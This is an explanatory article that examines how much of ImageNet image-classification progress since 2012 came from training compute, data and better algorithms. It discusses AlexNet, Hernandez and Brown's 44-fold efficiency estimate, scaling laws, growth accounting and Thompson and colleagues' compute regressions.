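# How much of image classification progress since 2012 came from compute, data and better algorithms

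## ImageNet and the idea of dividing up progress

In image classification, a program names the main object in a photograph by choosing from a fixed list of labels, such as dog breeds, kinds of truck and musical instruments. Since 2012 researchers have measured progress on this task mostly with ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. The best program of 2012 labeled roughly 60% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly on its first guess, and by 2022 the best score was 91%. Over those ten years researchers used far more computation, trained on far more images and invented better methods at the same time. Several studies have tried to work out how much of the gain came from each. The answer would help show whether progress in AI depends mainly on spending or on ideas.

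### The benchmark

ImageNet holds about 14 million images, sorted under some 22,000 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The studies of progress use a smaller part of it, ImageNet-1k, which comes from an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organizers built it. They chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, gathered candidate pictures from search engines in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the intended category. They ended up with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. When they rechecked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The category list has stayed the same since 2012, so scores from different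 years refer to the same task.

After the first contest, the organizers kept the test labels secret, and entrants had to submit their predictions to a server. Researchers outside the contest needed labels they could see, so they used the 50,000 validation images as their test set. This did no harm in 2012, when the winning team found that its validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. It is less clear that the practice is still harmless after a decade in which thousands of researchers have chosen models by their scores on the same images.

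Researchers measure accuracy in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is the correct label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is useful because each photograph has only one official label, even when it shows several things. If a photograph labeled "dog" also shows a bowl of cherries, a model that answers "cherry" has made only a minor mistake. Error is 100% minus accuracy.

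### AlexNet and after

The best top-5 error in the contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto reached 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. The Toronto entry, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, a program that slides small learned filters across the image and stacks the results in layers. Within a year nearly all entrants had switched to such networks. The winning error then fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5%.

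The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports 18.2% for a single network, 16.4% for an average of five, and 15.3% for an average of seven, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The result that started the era therefore already mixed the effects of compute, data and method. The team used a simpler activation function that made a small test network learn six times faster. They also used dropout, which switches off half the neurons at random during training to stop the network from memorizing its examples. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The memory of the team's graphics cards (GPUs) limited the network's size, and they expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger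 datasets to become available."

The models below recur in the studies of progress.

| Model | Year | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (single network) | 2012 | 59.3% | 81.8% | No |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | – | 89.9% | No |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76.2% | 92.9% | No |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2016 | 80.9% | – | No |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 77.1% | – | No |
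| BiT-L | 2019 | 87.5% | – | Yes |
| ViT-H/14 | 2020 | 88.6% | – | Yes |
| CoCa | 2022 | 91.0% | – | Yes |

All but the last two are convolutional networks. ResNet-50 introduced residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input around the layer and make very deep networks trainable. EfficientNet-B0 is a small network designed largely by automated search. ViT-H/14 is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them with an architecture first developed for text. CoCa also uses a Vision Transformer and learns from captions as well as labels. CoCa still leads the *ImageNet-1K* leaderboard on Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark records.

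The figures come from several sources that don't all use the same scoring rules. The top-1 scores for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 come from Codesota. The top-5 scores for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 come from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) and are for a single network tested on one central crop of each image, which is why GoogLeNet's error is about 10% rather than the 6.7% of its contest entry. AlexNet's score averages predictions over ten crops of each image, which adds about 1.5 points of top-1 accuracy on the 2010 test images. The entries for ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are calculated from the gaps between models in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). Differences of a point or two between rows therefore mean little, but the 30-point gap between AlexNet and CoCa is too large to be explained by scoring differences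 alone.

### Counting compute

Data is easy to count, at least roughly, since one can count images. Computation needs a formula. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in the final training run of a model. Training repeats a two-step cycle. In the forward pass the network computes its guess for an image. In the backward pass the training program works out how each of the network's parameters should change to make the guess better. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much: in each layer it needs one calculation for the layer's parameters and another for the layer's inputs, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass did. One forward pass plus a backward pass of double the cost gives a factor of three:

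training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × epochs × images

An epoch is one complete run through the training set.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used to train AlexNet. A forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, or 1.5 billion FLOP, since each multiply-add is two operations. The forward and backward passes together take about three times that. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, so the total is 3 × 1.5 billion × 90 × 1.2 million, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, which Erdil and Besiroglu also use as their unit of compute for every other model. Calculating from the hardware gives a similar result. Two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second, perform about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations in five and a half days at a third of that peak.

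Agreement this close is lucky. OpenAI aims only to be right within a factor of two or three, and some software counts a multiply-add as one operation instead of two, so mixing the conventions halves the total. These errors matter little when the models being compared differ in compute by a factor of thousands, but more when they differ by a factor of three. A subtler problem is that the baseline's error and compute figures don't match. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's top-1 error at 36.7%, which Krizhevsky and colleagues report for an average of seven networks, whereas 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP is the compute used to train one. The starting point thus looks about four percentage points better than its compute and data would justify.

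The compute and data used to train image classifiers have grown greatly since 2012. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. *CoCa* (2022) reports training its model for about the same time on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips. CoCa's examples came from two very large collections, one of labeled images and one of captioned images from the web. Multiplying its batch size by its number of training steps gives about 33 billion examples processed, counting repeats, compared with 108 million for AlexNet.

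The formula covers the final run only. Everything a team computed beforehand, while it tried out designs and settings, stays off the books.

### Growth accounting

The attempt to divide a gain among inputs that all grew at once has a long history in economics. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow asked how much of the growth in American output since 1909 came from more labor and more machinery, and how much from using them better. His method, growth accounting, rests on a simple identity:

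growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labor's share × growth of labor) + remainder

The shares come from national accounts. If owners of capital receive a third of all income, economists assume that 1% more capital raises output by a third of a percent. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labor by 1%. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and labor for about 0.7, and economists credit the remaining 1.3 points to technical progress. Solow found that this remainder accounted for about seven-eighths of the rise in output per hour worked.

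Economists infer the remainder by subtracting everything they managed to measure, so it includes every mistake and omission along with real invention. If workers became better educated but the accounts record only their hours, the effect of schooling is counted as technical progress. The economist Moses Abramovitz, who had made a similar calculation a year before Solow, called the remainder a measure of ignorance.

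The same accounting applies to image classification, with accuracy in place of output, and compute and images in place of capital and labor. Any gain in accuracy that compute and data do not explain is attributed to "better algorithms." If a team spent ten times its training budget on trying out designs and reported only the final run, the resulting gain would have no recorded input to match it, so it would count as algorithmic progress. So would gains from cleaner training images, or gains that came only from tuning a model to the 50,000 validation images.

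The problem is harder than Solow's for two reasons. First, he could get his weights from wages and profits, but no market prices the separate contributions of compute and data to an accuracy score, so researchers must estimate the weights from experiments or statistics. Second, the inputs depend on each other. A larger network may be useless without a method that stops it from memorizing its training set, and that method may help little on a small network. The credit each one gets then depends on which one researchers add first.

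### Effective compute and doubling times

A regularity known as a scaling law makes the estimation feasible. When researchers train the same kind of model with more compute, and data is not the bottleneck, the error tends to fall as a power of compute: error ≈ A / Cᵃ, where C is compute and A and a are constants. Each doubling of compute then removes the same fraction of the remaining error. With an exponent of 0.15, close to what Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for ImageNet, that fraction is about a tenth, and halving the error takes roughly 100 times the compute.

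With a scaling law, we can express a better algorithm in units of compute. If a new method reaches every accuracy level with half the operations the old one needed, it improves predicted accuracy as much as doubling the training compute would. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

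Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet rose 25-fold. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledge, since the first factor comes from the largest runs in any field of AI and the second from image classification alone. Effective compute is also a single number only if a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every accuracy level. If the method saves more at high accuracy, the efficiency gain depends on the accuracy level at which it is measured.

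Studies usually report efficiency gains as a doubling time, the time in which better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed accuracy. If efficiency rises by a factor F over a period of t months, it has doubled log₂ F times, and so

doubling time = t / log₂ F

The best-known estimate, from Hernandez and Brown, is a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2019. That is a doubling every 15.4 months (84 months divided by 5.46, the base-2 logarithm of 44), which they state as 16. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, gives a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

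Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a doubling time of nine months instead of 16, a difference that compounds over time. Over eight years, a 16-month doubling time gives six doublings and a 64-fold gain, while a nine-month doubling time gives nearly eleven doublings and a gain of about 1,600-fold.

Three questions follow from this: how large the shares of compute, data and algorithms are, how certain those shares are given everything that can end up in the remainder, and how large the returns to research are. These returns, usually written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the effort that goes into improving it. Calculating r requires both the efficiency doubling time and a measure of how fast the effort grew.

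## Retraining published networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown calculated their 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by comparing AlexNet with 15 later architectures. They counted the operations each network used in training to reach AlexNet's accuracy. They trained all the networks on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, so extra data can't explain any of the difference.

Fixing the accuracy also avoids the problem that a percentage point matters more at some accuracy levels than at others. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Computer scientists measure other software by how much computing it needs for a fixed task. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 practical optimization problems on which commercial solvers, running on the same hardware,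 doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a solver company designed that benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

### The experiment

For most of the networks, Hernandez and Brown used the example models that come with PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, and kept its suggested settings. Each run lasted 90 epochs and used the same optimizer, which adjusts the network's parameters after every batch of 256 images. The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, started at 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG (another 2014 design) and at 0.1 for most later networks. As a check, they trained ResNet-18 with three starting rates and three amounts of decay, and PyTorch's suggested values did best.

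They then noted how many epochs each network took to match AlexNet, and calculated its training compute up to that point.

The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of the study's own retrained AlexNet. The original network's 81.8% is higher partly because of its ten-crop scoring. The retrained network also differs a little from the original. According to PyTorch's *alexnet* page, the library's version follows a later paper's design and a simplified training recipe, and reaches 79.066% top-5 accuracy.

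The headline 44-fold gain comes from EfficientNet-B0, which Hernandez and Brown did not train. Mingxing Tan, one of the network's designers, sent them points from its learning curve and ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value. The 44-fold figure therefore compares runs by two teams using different settings. The most efficient network that Hernandez and Brown trained themselves was ShuffleNet v2, at 25 times AlexNet's efficiency.

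### Working out the 44-fold gain

The calculation needs only four numbers. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-B0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion:

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 69.3 / 1.56 ≈ 44

The number of images per epoch is the same for both and cancels out.

The absolute totals in the study's appendix are labeled with the wrong unit, teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations. AlexNet's entry of 266.1 would then be 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 times the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ that OpenAI had estimated two years earlier. The entries make sense in units of 10¹⁵ operations, since 90 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.77 billion operations per image × 3 (to cover the backward pass) is 266 × 10¹⁵. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list that accompanies the study, has the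 corrected figure of 3.1 teraflop/s-days. That is still only about half of the earlier estimate, because a multiply-add is counted as one operation instead of two. Neither problem affects the ratios between networks, since both change every total by the same factor.

Six networks, including AlexNet, were the most efficient of their time at reaching the target. The table splits each one's gain into two factors, fewer epochs and fewer operations per image, which multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

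| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Billion operations per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
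| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet, but it needs so many fewer epochs to reach AlexNet's accuracy that its total training compute is still much lower. The ShuffleNets save compute mainly by using very little per image. EfficientNet-B0 uses half as much compute per image as AlexNet and needs fewer epochs than any other network in the table. On a logarithmic scale, fewer epochs account for about four-fifths of EfficientNet-B0's savings but slightly less than half of ShuffleNet v2's, so whether progress came more from faster learning or from lower compute per image depends on the network.

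Hernandez and Brown call the saving in epochs "data efficiency." Counting repeats, EfficientNet-B0 trained on about 5 million images and AlexNet on 115 million. The term is easy to misread because both networks used the same 1.28 million photographs, and the experiment doesn't test whether EfficientNet-B0 could have matched AlexNet with fewer.

The trend was also less regular than a single doubling time suggests. Efficiency rose 4.3-fold in the first 27 months, then only about 2.6-fold in the next 31, and then nearly doubled in under three months when ShuffleNet followed MobileNet. Most well-known networks never held the efficiency record. ResNet-50, which came after GoogLeNet and is far more accurate when fully trained, needed almost twice GoogLeNet's compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 and a widened version of ResNet-50 needed more than AlexNet itself. After 2014, small networks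 set the records, and most of them were built for mobile phones and designed to use few operations.

### Which techniques produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques: batch normalization, residual connections, sparsity, better scaling and architecture search. Measuring each one's share would have required ablation, which means removing techniques one at a time from the successful networks and retraining them. Hernandez and Brown performed only a few ablations and otherwise relied on the inventors' own reports, while warning that inventors have an incentive to emphasize what is new in their work.

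Their largest single figure is a 14-fold reduction in training for batch normalization, which rescales the values entering each layer so that their average and spread stay similar from batch to batch. The figure comes from *Batch Normalization*, in which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) trained a variant of GoogLeNet with and without the technique. The original network took 31.0 million steps to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy. Adding batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million, a 2.3-fold reduction. Ioffe and Szegedy cut it to 2.1 million by also raising the learning rate fivefold, removing dropout, weakening another safeguard against memorization, shuffling the images more thoroughly and making several smaller changes.

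Batch normalization deserves credit for more than 2.3-fold, however, because it made some of the other changes possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold in the original network, which lacked batch normalization, its parameters grew beyond what the computer could represent. The higher rate works only with batch normalization, which in turn helps much less without the higher rate. Ablation can't isolate batch normalization's contribution either. Hernandez and Brown could not get a ShuffleNet to learn at all without it, though they suspected that choosing the starting parameters more carefully would have helped.

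The evidence for the other techniques is thinner:

- **Sparsity** means leaving out many of the possible connections between the parts of a network. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. Yet GoogLeNet uses more operations per image than AlexNet, and its whole gain came from needing fewer epochs, so it is hard to tell how much of it sparsity explains.
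- **Residual connections** are present in both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, but Hernandez and Brown give no separate figure for them.
- **Scaling** means choosing a suitable size for the network. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to about 1.4 times less depth, 1.2 times less width and 1.3 times lower image resolution, and it then reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute.
- **Architecture search** gets credit for EfficientNet-B0's 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet v2.

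The proportions for the smaller ResNet-50 come from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), which found that scaling works best when depth, width and resolution increase together. Each step up multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and resolution by 1.15, which roughly doubles the operations. The starting network, EfficientNet-B0, came from an automated search that scored designs on their accuracy and on how close they were to a target of 400 million operations per image. The search was therefore partly optimizing the quantity that Hernandez and Brown later measured. The 44-fold figure does not include the computation used for the search.

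These separate gains don't multiply to the total. Multiplying 14 for batch normalization, 4.3 for sparsity, 2.1 for scaling and 1.8 for search gives more than 200, even without counting residual connections. The same conflict appears in Hernandez and Brown's own breakdown of ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain. They credit sparsity with a factor of 4.3, which leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together, well below the 14 for batch normalization alone. The figures come from different networks and accuracy levels, and the techniques partly do the same job.

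Later experiments on language models found a similar overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to a small model both separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. The five techniques are therefore a reasonable list of what mattered, but we can't assign each one a percentage of the progress.

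### How the settings move the result

The learning rate schedule had a surprisingly large effect on measured efficiency. The standard schedule cuts the rate tenfold every 30 epochs. A high rate keeps the parameters jumping around a good solution, so accuracy tends to rise sharply when the rate drops. On this schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

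This choice is defensible, because people trained AlexNet with the stepwise schedule in 2012 and a better schedule is an algorithmic improvement. But part of the resulting gain then comes from the training recipe, even though the study lists its results by architecture.

The measured gain also depends on the target, which is AlexNet's own final score. AlexNet needs all 90 epochs to reach that score, although it had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and the last 28 added only 0.3 points. The newer networks pass the same score early in training, while they are still improving fast. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if the original team had stopped AlexNet at 62 epochs.

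Counting epochs in whole numbers also adds some uncertainty, especially for a network that needs only four. The table below shows how several changes affect the doubling time. The rows about stopping AlexNet early use Hernandez and Brown's 62 epochs. The rows with 31 epochs for ShuffleNet v2 show a hypothetical case in which, on the old schedule, it reached the target just after the first cut, as many networks did.

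| Comparison with AlexNet | Gain | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, as published | 44 | 15 (stated as 16) |
| EfficientNet-B0, if it took 3 epochs | 59 | 14 |
| EfficientNet-B0, if it took 5 epochs | 36 | 16 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AlexNet stopped at 62 epochs | 30 | 17 |
| ShuffleNet v2, as published | 25 | 16 |
| ShuffleNet v2, if it took 31 epochs | 16 | 18 |
| ShuffleNet v2 at 31 epochs, AlexNet stopped at 62 | 11 | 21 |

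The doubling time depends less than the overall gain on which networks are compared. Leaving out EfficientNet-B0, the one network that Hernandez and Brown did not train, barely changes the doubling time. Even in the least favorable row of the table it is 21 months, although the gain is three-quarters smaller, partly because the comparison ends a year earlier.

Other choices lower the estimate. Only AlexNet had been heavily optimized for AlexNet's level of accuracy. Later networks were designed for final accuracy, and some are too big for this target, as the shrunken ResNet-50 shows. Several reruns also ended below their published scores. ShuffleNet v1 reached 64.6% top-1 accuracy instead of 67.6%, and MobileNet v2 reached 68.5% instead of 72.0%. The retrained AlexNet probably started from better initial parameters than the original.

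Hernandez and Brown conclude that more tuning could only increase the gain, which is true if only the newer networks are tuned. But AlexNet's 90 epochs also reflect one particular training recipe, and a smoother schedule might have brought it to the target accuracy sooner. Each network's measured training compute is an upper limit on what it needs, so the ratio of two such measurements could be too high or too low.

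Erdil and Besiroglu also object that retrained old networks get an unnoticed benefit from later software, such as faster libraries for graphics cards, which would make the measured progress too small. Such libraries shorten training mostly by carrying out the same operations faster. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so the objection would carry more weight against a comparison of training times.

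Hernandez and Brown also compared the computation needed for inference, meaning the use of a finished network to label an image. Five years after AlexNet, an early ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times fewer operations, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. This figure doesn't depend on the number of training epochs. It compares only two networks, but it gives some reason to think that the training result is not just an artifact of the schedule.

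### Moore's law and the cost in dollars

Hernandez and Brown compare their 44-fold gain with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law. The 11-fold figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement of hardware prices. OpenAI says in its post announcing the study that the figure uses the long-run historical rate, a doubling every two years, and that the actual trend had recently slowed.

The 44-fold gain from better algorithms is a reduction in the number of operations, so it excludes hardware progress, which makes each operation cheaper. The two gains multiply. Suppose that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy cost $1,000 in 2012. By 2019, hardware progress at the Moore's law rate would cut the cost of the same run to about $90. Also switching to EfficientNet-B0 would cut it to about $2, nearly 500 times less than in 2012.

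Time and money don't always fall in proportion to the number of operations, though that example assumes they do. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three neural network designs by number of parameters, number of operations and processing speed, and finds that their ranking can reverse depending on the measure. A chip may run a large, regular calculation at close to full speed and a smaller, irregular one at a fraction of it. Tan and Le chose to minimize operations instead of running time because they had no particular hardware in mind. The 44-fold figure also leaves out savings from less precise arithmetic and from keeping graphics cards busier, which lower the cost without reducing the number of operations.

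Actual prices show how much these other factors can matter. DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, ranked training runs by the cost of reaching about 93% top-5 accuracy. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, and date the cheaper run to September 2017, but Stanford DAWN's results table dates it to September 2018. The $12.60 run trained a ResNet-50, a 2015 architecture, on Google's specialized chips, so its low cost did not come from a newer network design. Falling cloud prices, new hardware, better use of that hardware and better training recipes all contributed, and the dollar figure alone can't separate their effects.

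### What a controlled rerun can show

The experiment demonstrates its result directly, without relying on a statistical model of how accuracy responds to compute. ShuffleNet v2 reached 79.1% on the same images as AlexNet, with the same batch size and the same kind of optimizer, using a twenty-fifth of the operations. More data or more compute can't explain that. The training code is public, so others can repeat the experiment. OpenAI expected that more efficient networks existed that it did not know about and invited researchers to submit them, so efficiency may have improved more than it measured. However, its public list has no entry for AlexNet's level of accuracy after EfficientNet-B0, so the measured trend stops in May 2019.

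The experiment measures catch-up efficiency, the fall in the compute needed to match an accuracy already reached. It does not divide the rise from 60% to 91% among compute, data and algorithms. Estimating the share due to algorithms also requires an assumption about how accuracy depends on compute. With the scaling exponent of 0.15 used earlier, 44 times more effective compute would multiply the error by about 0.57, cutting AlexNet's top-1 error from 41% to about 23%. That would be a large part of the decade's improvement, but the exponent comes from a different study, and the calculation assumes that the 44-fold gain holds at every accuracy level. Hernandez and Brown did find a similar doubling time, 17 months, at ResNet-50's level, though from just two networks. They also believe that their method underestimates progress, because it does not count the progress involved in reaching an accuracy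 for the first time.

Results for image classification may not hold for other tasks. In translation from English to French, Hernandez and Brown estimate that the Transformer, the architecture Vision Transformers are based on, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. They found even faster gains in the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, but these were measured over a year or less and came mostly from single research groups improving their own systems.

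## The case that progress was mostly bought with compute

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute was needed over time to match AlexNet. But networks that used far more compute than AlexNet set most of the accuracy records, and a common view is that compute was the main cause of progress. In the strongest form of this view, new methods were necessary, but the ones that lasted were simple and general and keep improving as compute grows, so most of the gain came from the huge growth in compute after 2012.

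### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers tend to work as if their computing budget were fixed, which leaves adding knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that uses much more of it does better. His examples include chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, and speech recognition, where statistical methods displaced rules about words and the vocal tract.

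In Sutton's account, computer vision followed the same pattern. Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other hand-designed features. The winners of the 2010 ImageNet contest still used such features. Modern networks build in only convolution and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter, and they perform much better.

Sutton, however, compares kinds of algorithms and does not estimate how much of the progress came from compute, data or algorithms. Convolutional networks are an algorithmic invention. A reader could accept his whole essay and still credit most of the progress on ImageNet to better algorithms, as long as they were general.

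### The growth of the largest training runs

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives the best-known figure for this growth, a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Compute doubled every 3.4 months. A doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Better chips helped, but OpenAI attributes the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

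The 300,000-fold figure is for AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, so it doesn't describe image classification. OpenAI's estimates for individual models imply that VGG used about 18 times AlexNet's compute and Xception, a later image classifier, nearly 1,000 times. Xception's increase is still very large, but about 300 times smaller than AlphaGo Zero's.

The trend has since slowed somewhat. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

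### A regression across published networks

Growth in compute alone doesn't show that compute improved accuracy. To link the two, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, examined 1,058 papers on image classification and several other tasks. They searched an online preprint archive by task and benchmark, and read each paper for its accuracy, operation counts, hardware and training time. Many papers left these details out. The 127 papers on ImageNet described 166 models, but only 62 had usable operation counts, and the main regression covers 51. Where a paper gave only a network's size, they used the size to estimate the number of operations.

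They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute:

log₁₀(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀(compute per network pass)

Error here is top-1 error as a fraction, and compute is relative to AlexNet's. A slope of 0.11 means that compute must grow as the ninth power of 1/error (95% confidence interval 7th to 13.9th power), so halving the error takes about 500 times as much compute. Compute explains 43% of the variance in performance in this regression.

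Thompson and colleagues compare the ninth power with a theoretical best case, the fourth power. The best case assumes that a network needs at least as many parameters as training examples. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as the square of the number of examples. Error falls at best as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples and 16 times as much compute. In the data, halving the error took 500 times as much compute.

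The regression has an important weakness as evidence about training. Compute per network pass measures the computation needed to process one image, and leaves out how many images a network trained on and how many times each was used. Two networks of the same design count as equal even if one trained on a hundred times more photographs. Thompson and colleagues also tried a measure closer to training compute, the number of processors times their speed times the training time. The regression on this measure, which covers only 13 ImageNet networks, gave a fitted power of about 14, and compute explained 45% of the variance.

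### The projected cost of lower error

Thompson and colleagues extrapolated their results to estimate what lower error rates would cost. They used a power law and an exponential curve, which fit the existing data about equally well.

| Top-1 error on ImageNet | Compute, power law (FLOP) | Cost, power law | Compute, exponential (FLOP) | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the record in 2020) | 10²³ | $1 million | 10²³ | $1 million |
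| 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | 10³⁶ | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10¹²⁹ | $10¹¹² |

They did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that deep learning would have to become much more efficient or stop improving.

The projections depend heavily on the fitted power. In the power-law column, going from 11.5% to 5% error takes 100,000 times more compute, which matches the power of 14 fitted to just 13 networks. With the power of nine fitted to the larger sample, it would take about 1,800 times more compute and cost nearer $2 billion than $100 billion.

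CoCa's 91.0% accuracy, or 9.0% error, provides a partial check. If the compute needed rises as the 14th power of the factor by which error falls, cutting error from 11.5% to 9.0% should take about 30 times more compute. NoisyStudent, which held the record in 2020, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialized chips. CoCa trained for about as long on 2,048 newer ones. Even if each newer chip was five times as fast, CoCa used only about ten times as much compute as NoisyStudent, which is less than projected.

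The record has barely improved since 2022, and no model has reached 5% error, as Thompson and colleagues expected. But this is weak evidence that compute is the obstacle. Each photograph has only one official label, so some of the remaining errors may persist no matter how much compute researchers use.

### Variance explained is not a share of progress

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) write in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that computation explains 71% of the variance in ImageNet performance, and they cite the 2020 paper for that figure. The July 2020 text of that paper gives 43%, so the 71% may come from a later version or a larger dataset.

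Even 71% would not mean that compute produced 71% of the progress. Variance explained describes how models differ from one another, while progress is a change over time. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose researchers trained three networks in 2012 and three in 2020:

| Compute (invented) | Accuracy in 2012 (invented) | Accuracy in 2020 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
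| 10 | 60% | 65% |
| 100 | 70% | 75% |

Among the six networks, accuracy rises by about ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, and compute explains 91% of the variance in accuracy. Yet the best accuracy also rose from 70% to 75% while the largest amount of compute stayed the same, so that gain came from better methods.

The share of variance explained by compute can also understate how much compute contributed. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models and found that compute explained 32% of the variation in their scores, or 45% among models from major developers. Yet they attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. Those models used vastly more compute than earlier ones, but small models of similar size differ a great deal for other reasons, which lowers the share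 across the whole sample. Because the share depends on which models are in the sample, it is a poor guide to compute's contribution.

### Compute and date rise together

Newer networks tend to have both more compute and better methods. If a regression includes compute but not date, the effect of the better methods can end up in the estimate for compute. Suppose that log₁₀(error) falls by *a* for each tenfold increase in compute and by *b* for each year of better methods, and that compute grows steadily by *g* powers of ten a year. A regression on compute alone then gives a slope of

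a + b/g

instead of *a*. With a = 0.11, b = 0.04 and compute growing about threefold a year (g = 0.5), the slope would be 0.19. Halving the error would seem to take about 40 times more compute when it really takes about 500 times more.

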